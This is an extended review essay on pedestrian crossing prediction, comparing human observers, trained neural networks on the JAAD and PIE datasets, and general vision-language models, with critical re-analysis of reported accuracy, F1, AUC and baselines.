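In 2008, Schmidt and colleagues asked viewers of ordinary traffic scenes what they went by when judging whether a pedestrian would cross. *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed* (Theisen, Bergen and colleagues, 2025) reports the breakdown. Three quarters of the viewers' remarks concerned the pedestrian, and only 16% concerned the traffic. Head movements made up 28% of all remarks, the way the person was walking 24%, and legs and feet 10%.

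*Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) adds written reasons to the Toronto judgments. The 1,410 pedestrians who seemed to want to cross have 4,950 reasons, or about 3.5 each, while the other 432 have 657, or about 1.5 each. Perhaps wanting to cross produces more visible signs than not wanting to. One reason is usually enough for people who don't want to cross, such as that they are chatting or working at the roadside.

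The reasons people give afterwards are weak evidence of what they relied on. *Pedestrians at the kerb* (Schmidt and Färber, 2009) reports a more direct test. Viewers watched videos of natural traffic scenes and said whether the pedestrian would cross in the next moment. Some saw the full video, while others saw it with the pedestrian's head, the legs, the whole body or the surrounding traffic masked. The error rate rose only when the whole body was masked, which left viewers with only the person's path.

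Viewers mention the head most often, but they can still judge whether a pedestrian will cross when they can't see it. The most likely explanation is that several parts of the body show that a person is preparing to cross, so viewers can use the legs and the lean of the torso instead. Theisen and colleagues describe a motion-tracking experiment in which Kalantarov and colleagues timed these movements in people starting from a standstill. The head and shoulders moved forward about 0.8 seconds before the ankle, the hip, wrist and elbow about 0.6 seconds before it, and the knee about 0.3 seconds before it. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, so a driver or camera that waits for the foot to move loses useful warning time.

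It is more surprising that hiding the traffic made no difference, because whether people cross depends so much on the traffic. Viewers may have inferred the traffic from how the pedestrian responded to it, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

### Head turns first, walking speed later

Schmidt and Färber found which cues people can do without, but not when each cue becomes available. Theisen and colleagues measured this timing with pedestrians instead of viewers. Thirty-six people wore virtual-reality headsets and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. In the simulated city, each person walked down an alley and came to 40 two-lane roads in turn. A car approached from the left or the right on 36 of the roads, and the other four were empty. The cars had no driver, kept to a steady 30, 40 or 50 km/h and did not react to the pedestrian. Each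 car set off when the person was 5.5 metres from the kerb, just before the road came into view, so everyone judged the same gaps regardless of walking speed.

The pedestrians turned their heads in a fairly regular order. Most looked left first, where the nearer lane's traffic comes from in Germany. If they saw the car there, they watched it for about a second. Those who were going to cross then turned their heads to check the other side, at a peak speed of 80 to 100 degrees per second, and looked back at the car before stepping out. Those who were going to wait turned their heads about half as fast and half a second to a second later, and mostly kept watching the car. This makes sense because someone who has decided to let the car pass has no urgent reason to check the far lane. It also fits the suggestion that a pedestrian who stands and stares at a driver is asking to be let across.

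The team then used AUC, on which 0.5 is chance, to test how well each cue distinguished people who crossed from those who waited. Between one and two seconds after the car set off, when people were about four metres from the kerb, head turning scored 0.67 and walking speed 0.60. Over the first three seconds, the scores were 0.71 and 0.64. People who were going to wait then slowed down, and walking speed was the better cue from the fourth second onwards. When people reached the kerb, after five or six seconds, walking speed scored 0.99 and head turning 0.77.

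An AUC of 0.71 is well short of perfect prediction. The scores may also overstate how well both cues predict crossing, because the researchers computed them separately for each participant, by comparing that person's crossings with their waits. A car encountering a stranger has no record of how much that person usually turns their head.

Several features of the simulator could have favoured the head in the comparison. The treadmill carried people back to its centre when they stopped, so slowing down took about twice as long as on a street, and walking speed may have become informative later than it would outdoors. The headset showed about half of a normal field of view, which probably made people turn their heads further. People had no shop windows or other pedestrians to look at, so they turned their heads almost only to look at traffic. Theisen and colleagues found that with some other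 settings for smoothing the data, the head's early advantage remained but was no longer statistically significant.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports this. In a 2014 experiment cited by Theisen and colleagues, Kloeden and colleagues fitted motion sensors to the heads of people walking along a pavement. From head movements alone, they could tell that a person would turn to cross the road, on average 3.8 seconds before the person's path visibly changed direction. A car at 30 km/h covers 32 metres in that time. The same team also found that people who walked up to the road and stopped no longer looked both ways but watched the approaching vehicle.

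### How many seconds ahead

These experiments measure when the information is available, not how soon human observers can use it. Researchers have mostly studied the second question by comparing people with machines, and in the early comparisons people did better. *Will the pedestrian cross?* (2011) presented a system that predicted, less than a second ahead, whether a pedestrian would keep walking or stop. It used the person's position and the movement of pixels from one video frame to the next. Human observers did best, this system came second, and a standard tracking method that used position alone did worse.

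Keller and Gavrila's *Will the Pedestrian Cross?* (2014) compares four prediction systems. All four predicted about equally well for pedestrians who kept walking. For those who stopped at the kerb, the two that used image motion placed the person 10 to 50 centimetres more accurately, at horizons of up to 0.77 seconds. That can be the difference between placing someone on the kerb and placing them in the road. But a car at 50 km/h covers nearly 11 metres in 0.77 seconds, which is not enough distance to stop in. Theisen and colleagues cite the article for the claim that people still predicted better than machines well before the event, but that claim is now out of date as a description of machines.

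Elahi, Li and Tian (2024), in *Exploring Collective Theory of Mind on Pedestrian Behavioral Intentions*, tested predictions further ahead. They took 24 videos from the same year of recordings as *PSI* and made three clips from each, ending 1, 3 and 5 seconds before a chosen moment. In half of the videos, the pedestrian started or stopped walking at that moment, and in the other half the pedestrian carried on as before. Two clips were too short to use, which left 70. The researchers worded the question in three ways, one for each of three groups of 40 online workers, and collected ten answers per clip from each group.

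| Question | Individual answers that were right | Clips the group got right | Changes the group foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the pedestrian be doing? | 51% | 53% | 5 of 34 |
| Will the pedestrian start walking (or stop)? | 52% | 67% | 27 of 34 |
| Will the pedestrian continue? | 49% | 51% | 5 of 34 |

With the neutral question, 76% of the answers were that the pedestrian would carry on doing the same thing, although nearly half of the clips ended in a change. Elahi and colleagues call this tendency to expect no change status quo bias. It is mostly sensible in ordinary traffic, since people usually keep doing what they are doing from one second to the next, but it leads to more errors in a test where about half the pedestrians change. It is still a problem for someone whose job is to spot the one pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

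Asking whether the pedestrian would start to do something different removed the bias, and the group's score rose from 53% to 67%. But individual answers were right only 52% of the time, hardly better than with the neutral question. The group's score rose because the researchers counted a clip as correct if at least five of the ten answers were right, so a tie was a success. If all ten people had guessed at random, they would have met that standard on about 62% of the clips. The group met it on 47 of the 70, about three more than expected by chance.

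The scores for the different time gaps come from the same question, so the same caution applies. The group was right about 19 of 24 clips (79%) one second ahead, 14 of 24 (58%) three seconds ahead and 14 of 22 (64%) five seconds ahead. People tossing coins would average about 15, 15 and 14. Only the one-second score looks like skill, and with so few clips even that is uncertain. Elahi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three gaps. They compare these scores with those of published algorithms, which reached about 79% at one second and fell to just under 59% beyond two. This comparison is weak support for their conclusion that people hold up better over longer gaps, because the algorithms were tested on different clips and the group's 58% at three seconds was no better than the algorithms' score.

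The place may matter as much as the time. The group judged 75% of the clips correctly at spots with signals, signs or marked crossings, and 59% elsewhere. This difference was not statistically significant either, but it would be expected if viewers were relying partly on traffic rules.

The Toronto viewers almost never missed a pedestrian who crossed and did far better than the later group, but they had an easier question. They had to say whether someone wanted to cross, at any time, while the later group had to say what someone would be doing at a particular second. Viewers seem to be good at picking out who is interested in the road and much less good at predicting when that person will move. The *PSI* annotators' disagreements about timing fit this.

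### Five people and two chatbots at night

The most recent direct comparison, by Takken and You (2026), used dashcam video from Amsterdam, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Madrid, New York and Tokyo. Each of the 115 clips showed two seconds of video, then went black as the pedestrian reached the point of crossing or not crossing. The study left out people walking along the pavement parallel to the car, which removed many of the cases where the answer was easily no. Five people with driving licences, ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered yes or no to whether the pedestrian in each clip would cross.

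Of the 115 pedestrians, 32 crossed, so always answering no would have scored 72%. The people averaged 88%, ChatGPT 79% and Gemini 60%. The people identified 86% of the pedestrians who crossed, and 76% of their predictions of crossing were correct. For ChatGPT these figures were 66% and 62%. With 20 clips or fewer per city, results by city vary widely. In Tokyo, ChatGPT got all 20 right and the people averaged 87%. In Buenos Aires, the people had their lowest score, 80%, and ChatGPT scored 65%. One person assigned all the correct answers, which adds some further uncertainty. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

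On this evidence, people clearly did better than two general-purpose models that had not been trained for the task, but they still missed about one in seven of the pedestrians who crossed, even though the video ran up to the moment of decision. This miss rate does not predict how often drivers would hit pedestrians, because a driver can slow down for someone who will probably stay put, whereas a viewer has to give the likelier answer. Viewers could express doubt on Rasouli and colleagues' five-point scale, but the counts use rounded answers.

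In New York a lamppost briefly hid a badly lit pedestrian. All five people kept track of the pedestrian and correctly predicted a crossing, but Gemini did not. In Hong Kong a pedestrian came into view late because the car was moving fast. ChatGPT wrongly predicted a crossing, while the five people correctly predicted that the pedestrian would not cross. In Madrid all the people and models wrongly predicted that a pedestrian would not cross. The pedestrian was standing still at the roadside, with nothing in their posture to suggest movement, while someone else in the picture was already crossing on red. Then the traffic light, which was out of the frame, turned green and the pedestrian walked. The pedestrian had probably intended to cross all along, and a driver at that junction would also have had their own traffic light to look at.

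## Neural networks trained to predict pedestrian crossing

The two chatbots in the night-time test had no special training in judging pedestrians, but researchers have also built many networks solely to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. These networks learn from thousands of short clips of people near roads, each labelled with whether the person went on to cross.

Most of these networks are trained on two dashcam video datasets, JAAD and PIE. JAAD was built to study how drivers and pedestrians behave around a crossing, and according to *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), its bounding boxes mark only road users who interacted with the driver or needed the driver's attention. It has 346 clips, mostly 5 to 10 seconds long, from North America and Europe. Its behavioural split contains the 686 pedestrians with detailed behaviour labels, most of whom cross, and the full version adds 2,100 bystanders.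 PIE has six hours of footage, includes people who only stood near the road, and records the car's speed.

In the usual test, a network receives 16 frames, about half a second of video, and predicts whether the pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later.

### From sixteen frames to one probability

Rahman, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a typical recent network, ADAPT, in *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction*. For each video frame from a car approaching a pedestrian at the kerb, ADAPT receives four images: a crop of the pedestrian, a depth map of that crop, a depth map of the whole scene, and a version of the scene in which other software has labelled every pixel as road, car, person and so on.

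It also receives 41 numbers per frame: the car's speed, four for the position of the bounding box (the rectangle around the woman), and 36 for her pose, given as the estimated positions of points on her body.

1. An image network turns each picture into a grid of 8 by 8 cells, with 256 numbers per cell describing what is there.
2. A motion network goes through the 16 sets of 41 numbers in order and summarises how speed, box and pose are changing.
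3. The next stage combines the pictures. The depth map helps to determine which parts of the colour crop to emphasise, and the other way round, and the two scene pictures do the same for each other. A "gate" then sets how much weight the close-up gets compared with the scene.
4. ADAPT now has two different blends of the pictures and one summary of the motion. It scores how relevant each of the three is to each of the others and to itself, keeps the two highest scores in each case and ignores the third.
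5. A last network compares the 16 frames with one another and produces a single number between 0 and 1. At 0.5 or above, the answer is "will cross".

The fourth step is the main novelty. If the scores were 2, 1 and 0.5, an ordinary network would mix the three sources at 63%, 23% and 14%. ADAPT drops the weakest and mixes the other two at 73% and 27%, so that a source with no useful information, such as a poor depth map, can't dilute the rest.

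Rahman and colleagues tested this by switching back to the ordinary method, and AUC on JAAD's behavioural split fell from 0.72 to 0.68. This is weak evidence, because they report the complete network's F1 on that split as 0.83 in the main comparison and 0.79 in the test of components, a difference as large as the effect of any component.

The network's output is also not quite a probability, because Rahman and colleagues weight the rarer outcome more heavily in training so that the network can't do well by ignoring it. In PIE, 28% of the pedestrians cross, so an error on a crosser would count about 2.6 times as much as an error on anyone else. A network that learned perfectly would then output odds 2.6 times too high. A true chance of 28% would come out as 50%, and the 5% chance at which it was worth slowing for the woman would come out as about 12%. Dividing the output odds by 2.6 would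 correct this.

### From 79% to 92%

Rasouli and colleagues published a network along with the PIE dataset in 2019 and reported 79% accuracy. ADAPT reported 92% on the same dataset seven years later. The two networks had different prediction tasks, so the 13-point difference is not a direct measure of progress.

The 2019 figure measures agreement with the panel of viewers on whether a pedestrian *wanted* to cross. The viewers said yes for 77% of the pedestrians in the dataset, so a program that always answered yes would have scored about 77%, and the 2019 network scored barely higher. ADAPT's figure measures whether it predicted what the pedestrian did. A program that always answered no would be right for 72% of PIE's pedestrians, and ADAPT scored well above that. A few researchers still train on opinions. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*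 (2026), for example, uses the *PSI* annotators' judgements.

Progress on PIE has been slower among networks that predict the action. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, a 2021 network called PCPA has 87% accuracy and ADAPT has 92%, a gain of five points in five years. That may overstate recent progress, because *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2023 network, VMI, with the same 92% accuracy as ADAPT and a higher F1, 0.87 against 0.83. Rahman and colleagues compare ADAPT with VMI for speed but not for accuracy.

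VMI's own score has problems. Vinkestijn and You (2026) examined its public code for *GLANCE-LT* and found that it splits the clips at random and uses the training data for validation, which is supposed to test the network on examples it hasn't learned from. They restored the usual split, retrained VMI to predict two to four seconds ahead, and got accuracies between 57% and 66%. The longer horizon can't fully explain these low scores, because TrEP, another 2023 network they retrained, scored 78% to 87%.

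*TrajFusionNet+* (2026) reports the best results so far on both datasets. Its model draws the pedestrian's predicted path onto the image before predicting whether they will cross.

ADAPT's 92% is not directly comparable with the 88% that five people scored at night, because the clips differ and the people watched right up to the moment of decision, while ADAPT had to predict one to two seconds earlier. Rahman and colleagues did not show their clips to people.

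### How well "always yes" does

On JAAD's behavioural split, Rahman and colleagues report accuracy of 0.74, precision of 0.76, recall of 0.92, F1 of 0.83 and AUC of 0.70 for ADAPT. The F1 equals ADAPT's F1 on PIE, but whether it is good depends on what share of the people in the test crossed. Rahman and colleagues do not give that share, though it can be calculated from their scores.

Call the share of crossers s. The network misses 8% of them, which is 0.08 × s of all the cases. It catches 0.92 × s. Since 24% of its "will cross" answers are wrong for every 76% that are right, its false alarms come to 0.92 × s × 0.24 / 0.76, or 0.29 × s. All its errors together are therefore 0.37 × s. An accuracy of 0.74 means that errors make up 0.26 of the cases, so

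s = 0.26 / 0.37 = 0.70.

Because the published scores are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 67% to 74%.

So in 100 cases, about 70 people cross and 30 don't. ADAPT answers "will cross" for about 84 of them and is right about 64. Of the 30 people who don't cross, it recognises about 10. A program that answered "will cross" every time would compare with it like this:

| | ADAPT | Always "will cross" |
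|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The F1 score is almost useless here. Of the five metrics, only AUC clearly shows that ADAPT has learned something, and its value of 0.70 is modest.

The published counts for this split disagree, so they don't settle the question. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention* (2021) reports 495 pedestrians crossing and 191 "about to cross", or 72% crossers. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022) reports 402 crossers among 648 pedestrians, or 62%. *High Efficiency Pedestrian Crossing Prediction* (2022) reports 1,760 crossing events and 374 others, or 82% crossing. The first two papers count people and the third counts events, and none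 of them counts ADAPT's test clips.

The same arithmetic on most of the older networks in Rahman and colleagues' table implies that about 62% of their test cases were crossings. With the same precision and recall on that mix, ADAPT's accuracy would have been 0.77, so it was probably tested on a different mix. On the older networks' mix, always answering "will cross" without using the video would score about 0.62 for accuracy and 0.77 for F1. The six networks from 2020 to 2022 did no better, with accuracies of 0.56 to 0.62 and F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.75.

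Applied to ADAPT's scores on the full version of JAAD, the method gives a crossing share of 18%, which matches the share in Rasouli and Kotseruba's test samples. Including all the bystanders in the full version raises ADAPT's accuracy to 0.91, nine percentage points above always predicting that the pedestrian won't cross, but lowers its F1 score to 0.76.

On PIE, two older networks have F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.92, far above ADAPT's 0.83. Their scores imply that 79% and 68% of the test cases were positive, although only about a quarter of PIE's pedestrians cross. Their developers probably treated "will not cross" as the positive case, in which case their F1 scores measure something different from ADAPT's.

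### Which inputs matter

Azarmi and colleagues took five networks trained on PIE and shuffled one input at a time between clips of similar situations. A network might get the right pictures of one pedestrian but the bounding box of another. A larger drop in scores meant that the network depended more on the shuffled input.

Shuffling the bounding box cut accuracy by about 9%. Shuffling the car's speed cut it by about 5%, the picture of the pedestrian and their surroundings by slightly less, and the pose by only about 1%. This order hardly changed from one network to the next. People, by contrast, say they look mostly at the head, the legs and the way someone is walking. Azarmi and colleagues point out that software often gets the pose wrong when a pedestrian is far away or partly hidden, whereas the boxes are among the most accurate data in PIE.

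The speed of the car probably matters more than its second place suggests. Azarmi and colleagues shuffled speeds within groups of clips, some of which contained only clips with similar speeds. In the group where the car was standing still, shuffling replaced one zero with another and changed nothing. The bounding box also carries some information about speed, since it grows as the car approaches. Stronger evidence comes from a network they trained on the car's speed alone, which reached an AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74 without any information about the pedestrian. PCPA, which uses pictures, pose and boxes as well as speed, did only slightly better, with 0.86 and 0.77.

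Vinkestijn and You found much the same with a vision-language model, a general model that takes images with text and answers in text. They fine-tuned it on PIE's clips and instructed it to check seven cues, including a sentence giving the car's recent speed. They also retrained it with different cues left out.

| Cues in the instructions | AUC, 2 seconds ahead | AUC, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|
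| None | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Head and gaze only | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Traffic light only | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Car's speed only | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| All seven except speed | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| All seven | 0.86 | 0.78 |

At two seconds, the speed sentence alone helped as much as all seven cues together. This comparison slightly favors speed, because the pictures still showed the pedestrian's head and the traffic light when the instructions left them out, while the speed appeared only in the text.

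### When the driver has already noticed

One reason a car's speed might predict what a pedestrian does is that pedestrians respond to cars. People seldom step out in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h, and that would be true even if it had no driver.

The other reason is that drivers respond to pedestrians. Suppose a human driver sees the woman at the kerb, guesses from her posture that she is about to cross, and slows from 23 to 18 km/h. A network trained on the recording can learn that pedestrians tend to cross when the car slows, and so predict her crossing from the driver's reaction. Azarmi and colleagues think the speed-only network had learned this. PIE can't show how much of the effect comes from each reason, because a person was driving in every clip.

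The researchers tested the networks with misleading car speeds. In clips where the car slowed and the pedestrian crossed, they replaced the speeds with ones from clips where the car held steady, and F1 fell by about 10%. It fell by about as much when they gave slowing speeds to clips where the car held steady and the pedestrian didn't cross. Both results fit either explanation.

The clips in which the driver's behaviour gave no warning are more worrying, because they contain the pedestrians a driver most needs to be warned about. In 17 clips, the pedestrian crossed while the car was accelerating. The best of the five networks predicted 7 of these crossings, and the two worst predicted 2 each. In another 28, the car had a green light but was turning into the road that the pedestrian was crossing. The networks predicted between 6 and 13 of these. Both samples are small.

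An automated car has no human driver whose reactions could help the network. If the car keeps its speed because its software has not yet recognised that a pedestrian is likely to cross, the network treats the steady speed as evidence that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. Its estimate of the chance of crossing drops, which gives the car even less reason to slow down. If the car brakes for a pothole, the estimates for everyone on the pavement may go up. None of these studies let a network's predictions control a car, so we can't tell from them how strong this loop would be in practice.

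Replacing speed with a less revealing input helps only a little. Azarmi and colleagues retrained three networks on the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian was shrinking. PCPA's accuracy was 0.84 with this input, against the 0.87 listed for the original. When they repeated the first of their swaps, AUC fell by 7%, compared with 13% when the input was speed. This makes sense, because a driver who brakes for a pedestrian also closes the distance more slowly.

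JAAD contains no speed measurements, so researchers have to leave speed out or estimate it from the video. Rahman and colleagues list speed among ADAPT's inputs on JAAD but do not say where the values came from.

### Head turns and eye gaze

A network that depended less on the driver would have to get more from the pedestrian, and the most promising cue is head direction. Vinkestijn and You compared crossers and non-crossers in PIE four seconds before the event and found that 73% of crossers had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of non-crossers. The groups differed little in movement, with 38% of crossers and 30% of non-crossers moving towards the road. This agrees with the treadmill experiment, in which head turns separated crossers from waiters earlier than walking speed did.

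Vinkestijn and You calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds between 30 and 70 km/h, so a prediction four seconds ahead is useful. The usual test covers predictions one to two seconds ahead, and only 14 of the 40 papers they reviewed test beyond two seconds. Their best system adds the vision-language model's estimate to that of TrEP, which uses only bounding boxes and speed. Four seconds ahead, it has an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 81%, compared with 0.83 and 78% for TrEP alone. Always answering "will not cross" would be 73% accurate. They chose each system's threshold using half of the test clips and scored it on the other half, which gives a small advantage that a car on the road wouldn't have.

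The instruction to look at the head helped when it was the only cue, as the table shows. With the other six cues in place, removing it made almost no difference at four seconds (AUC 0.79 without it and 0.78 with it). Either the other cues provide the same information, or the model can't get much information from a face that is a few pixels wide.

Better measurements of where people look have brought only small gains so far. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) had 51 people wearing eye-tracking headsets walk across a virtual shopping street while automated shuttles came towards them at 15 km/h. A network then used two seconds of a person's walk to predict their path over the next two seconds, whereas the task on JAAD and PIE is to predict whether someone will cross.

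Using only movement and distance to the shuttle, the network predicted where the person would end up with an average error of 23.9 centimetres. Adding head direction cut the error by 3.0%, and adding eye direction instead cut it by 4.0%, or less than a centimetre. Adding facts about the situation, such as the shuttle's angle of approach and whether it would yield, cut it by 5.2%. Adding both eye direction and these facts cut it by 8.5%, almost the sum of their separate gains, so they seem to provide different information.

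The advantage of eye data over head data is doubtful. The difference is statistically significant by the usual test, but mostly not after Li and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons. It was clearest when the shuttle came from a sharp angle behind the walker's shoulder, where people had to turn to look for it. Simple gaze labels, such as whether someone was looking at a shuttle, made the predictions slightly worse. The most detailed labels, which recorded which of four things the person was looking at, cut the error by 2.6%, compared with 4.0% for the best version of continuous gaze direction.

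Pedestrians don't wear eye trackers, so a car's cameras would have to estimate their gaze from a distance. At the distances that matter, the car will usually have to rely on head orientation instead.

### Another dataset, another country

A predictor has to work on streets it wasn't trained on. Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven networks on PIE and on each version of JAAD, then tested each network on the datasets it hadn't learned from. They left out the car's speed because JAAD doesn't include it. All eleven performed worse when trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse, and some did worse than random guessing. General video networks did about as well as those designed for pedestrians, so the ranking on a single dataset is weak evidence of which design is best.

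They also checked calibration by grouping predictions by the network's confidence and comparing that confidence with the share that were correct. To approximate real use, they trained three copies of each network, each on a different dataset, and averaged their predictions. On the full version of JAAD, two networks had nearly the same F1, 0.37 and 0.35, but the first network's confidence differed from its accuracy by 4 percentage points on average and the second's by 19. If a car should slow down at a 5% chance of crossing, an estimate that is off by 19 points is useless.

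Recent networks still perform much worse on a dataset they were not trained on. Vinkestijn and You trained several on PIE and tested them on JAAD's behavioural split, with speeds estimated from the video. When predicting three seconds ahead, TrEP's AUC fell from 0.87 on PIE to 0.44 on JAAD, slightly worse than chance. At one second it fell from 0.87 to 0.61. Their own vision-language model fell less at three seconds, from 0.83 to 0.57. At four seconds it had the best AUC on JAAD, 0.63 against 0.56 for the next network, but that lead could easily be luck because JAAD has only 59 usable clips that far ahead, about 20 of which show a crossing.

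In the same test, the network with the highest accuracy at four seconds, 70%, predicted that almost nobody would cross and had an AUC of 0.48.

People in different places cross differently, but that may not be the main reason for these failures. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, used recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo who crossed the same virtual street. The people in Tokyo were more cautious. Where there was no zebra crossing, they waited a median of 12.7 seconds, compared with 9.5 in Saarbrücken, and chose larger gaps between cars.

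The networks in this study were tiny, and their input was not video but 14 numbers, such as how long someone had waited and the largest gap they had let pass. When there was a zebra crossing nearby, a network predicted with 94% accuracy whether people in the country it was trained on would use it, and with about 91% accuracy for people in the other country. Predictions of which gap people would choose were only slightly worse for the other country, but predictions of the path they would walk worsened more. The average path error for the Tokyo group rose from 0.67 to 0.95 metres when the network had trained on the German group.

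These losses are mostly much smaller than those between PIE and JAAD, even though the people in the two cities were 9,000 kilometres apart. The street, cars and measuring equipment were identical, and a gap of five seconds means the same thing in both cities. The meaning of a bounding box 80 pixels high, however, depends on the camera and the width of the road. JAAD and PIE also differ in how their pedestrians were selected, so the networks were tested on a different mix of people as well as different images.

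Zhang and colleagues also trained one network on both groups together. It was correct about 95% of the time in each country, slightly more often than networks trained on that country's data alone.

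## General vision-language models shown pedestrians and gestures

ADAPT does only the job its developers trained it for, whereas a general vision-language model can answer questions about pedestrians without being trained on them first. It cuts each picture into patches, turns each patch and each word into a list of numbers, and computes the probability of each possible next word. To find out whether the woman at the kerb will cross, a researcher can give the model the video, type the question and add "answer yes or no". Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model gets no examples of the task.

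The result depends on the wording of the question. For a pedestrian waiting for a gap in traffic, "does she intend to cross?" and "will she be crossing one second from now?" have different correct answers.

A one-word answer also doesn't show how sure the model is. In the earlier example, it was worth slowing for anyone with more than about a 5% chance of stepping out, but a "no" could mean any chance from 0% to 50%. Vinkestijn and You avoided this by using the probabilities their model gave to "yes" and "no". If it gives "yes" a probability of 30% and "no" 10%, with the rest spread over other words, they count the chance of crossing as 75%. Most of the studies below used only the one-word answer.

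### Gemini 2.5 Pro on half-second clips

In *Seeing Beyond Frames*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on JAAD's behavioural split. Earlier tests had given OpenAI's models a series of still frames, but Gemini could take video directly. The model watched half-second clips and predicted whether the pedestrian would be crossing one second later. The prompt told Gemini that it was an autonomous vehicle with a dashboard camera, listed factors to consider, such as posture, movement, the car's own motion and road markings, and asked for a one-word answer. The team then varied what they supplied with the video.

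| Input | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain video | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Plain video and car's speed | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Plain video and box coordinates | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Video with a box drawn round the pedestrian | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Video with drawn box, and car's speed | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Video with drawn box, and box coordinates | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Video with drawn box, speed and box coordinates | 0.68 | 0.64 |

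The car's speed helped most, although JAAD describes it only in words such as "decelerating". A person was driving, so Gemini may have been using the speed to detect the driver's reaction to the pedestrian, as the trained networks seem to have done. Typing in the box's coordinates made the predictions worse, even though trained networks rely on the box more than on anything else. Gemini had to work out the box's position in the picture from a string of digits.

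Zambare and colleagues present the 73% as a new best for this dataset, but a program that ignored the video and always answered "crossing" would probably have scored higher, with about 80% accuracy and an F1 of 0.89 against Gemini's 73% and 0.80. By the method used earlier for ADAPT, Gemini's recall of 0.69 and precision of 0.96 imply that about 80% of the test cases were crossings. The other input combinations imply 81% to 83%.

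Gemini did get some information from the clips. In 100 such cases, it would answer "crossing" for about 57 people and be right about 55 of them, but about 25 of the other 43 would cross too. In the full version of JAAD, where only 18% of people cross, the same error rates would mean that about 7% of the people Gemini labelled "not crossing" still crossed. That is above the 5% at which it was worth slowing down, so a car would have to slow whatever Gemini answered.

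The comparison with earlier general models is also weaker than it looks. Zambare and colleagues report a gain of 18 points over GPT-4V and 6 over GPT-4o, but the published scores imply that about three quarters of the GPT-4V test cases were crossings, compared with about half of the GPT-4o ones. AUC does not depend on that mix. Without the car's speed, GPT-4V had an AUC of 0.61 and Gemini had 0.58 to 0.62. With both speed and box coordinates, GPT-4o had 0.65 and Gemini had 0.64. Most of the apparent progress seems to come from giving the model the speed and leaving out the box coordinates.

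In the paper's example of good reasoning, Gemini predicts that a pedestrian at a marked crossing will cross "as they have already initiated the action". The prediction is correct, but the pedestrian had already started crossing.

### Adding information to the prompt in layers

Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, focused on prompt wording. They first asked GPT-4V a bare question, then added information in layers. For each layer they wrote 13 prompts, had ChatGPT rephrase them over 40 rounds, and kept the ones that did best on 365 clips from JAAD, PIE and a third dataset.

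| What the prompt contained | Accuracy on those clips |
|---|---|
| A role and a plain question | 54% |
| Also an instruction to look at posture, limbs and body orientation | 62% |
| Also the car's speed as a number | 64% |
| Or the car's speed described in words | 70% |
| Or how the speed had changed over the last moments | 72% |

In the plain prompt, GPT-4V was asked whether the pedestrian intended to cross, but the labels record whether the pedestrian did cross. The Toronto viewers answered nearly the same question, and their answers correctly predicted crossing 51% of the time. GPT-4V's 54% is therefore weak evidence that it misjudged people's intentions. Prompts with words like "desire" and "tendency" also did badly, perhaps for the same reason. The best prompts broke the task into steps, such as looking first at how close the person was to the road and then at how they moved.

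On the test clips, GPT-4V averaged 74% on JAAD and 81% on PIE. Azarmi and colleagues list seven trained networks that score between 81% and 91% on PIE, yet conclude that the larger general models consistently outperform trained networks. GPT-4V also had to predict only half a second ahead, while trained networks are usually tested on predictions one to two seconds ahead.

In all twelve of these results, from four general models on three datasets, precision is exactly 0.02 above F1 and recall exactly 0.01 below it. Separately measured scores would hardly ever follow that pattern, so the table warrants some caution.

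### Through the pedestrian's own eyes

*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* used two seconds of video from the pedestrian's own viewpoint, whereas a car's camera sees the pedestrian from outside, often at a distance. Each model had to choose the pedestrian's most likely action in the next second, "cross" or "yield". The pedestrian isn't visible in the video, so a model has to work from what the person is looking at and how the view moves. This task is closer to the one facing an assistant in smart glasses than to a driver's. The 6,047 clips came from the virtual street with automated shuttles, and the test and training clips came from different people.

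Macro F1, in the table below, is the average of the F1 scores for "cross" and "yield". A model that gives the same answer nearly every time gets a low macro F1.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Seconds per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yield" | 0.57 | 0.36 | – |
| Five general models, zero-shot | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.1 to 1.4 |
| The best of those five, told to think step by step | 0.57 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
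| The same model, with detailed steps to follow | 0.59 | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Small network trained on the task | 0.73 | 0.72 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.1 |
| GroundVQA, fine-tuned | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.007 |

The five general models were versions of Qwen and InternVL, open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Without training, they did only 1 to 6 points better than always answering "yield".

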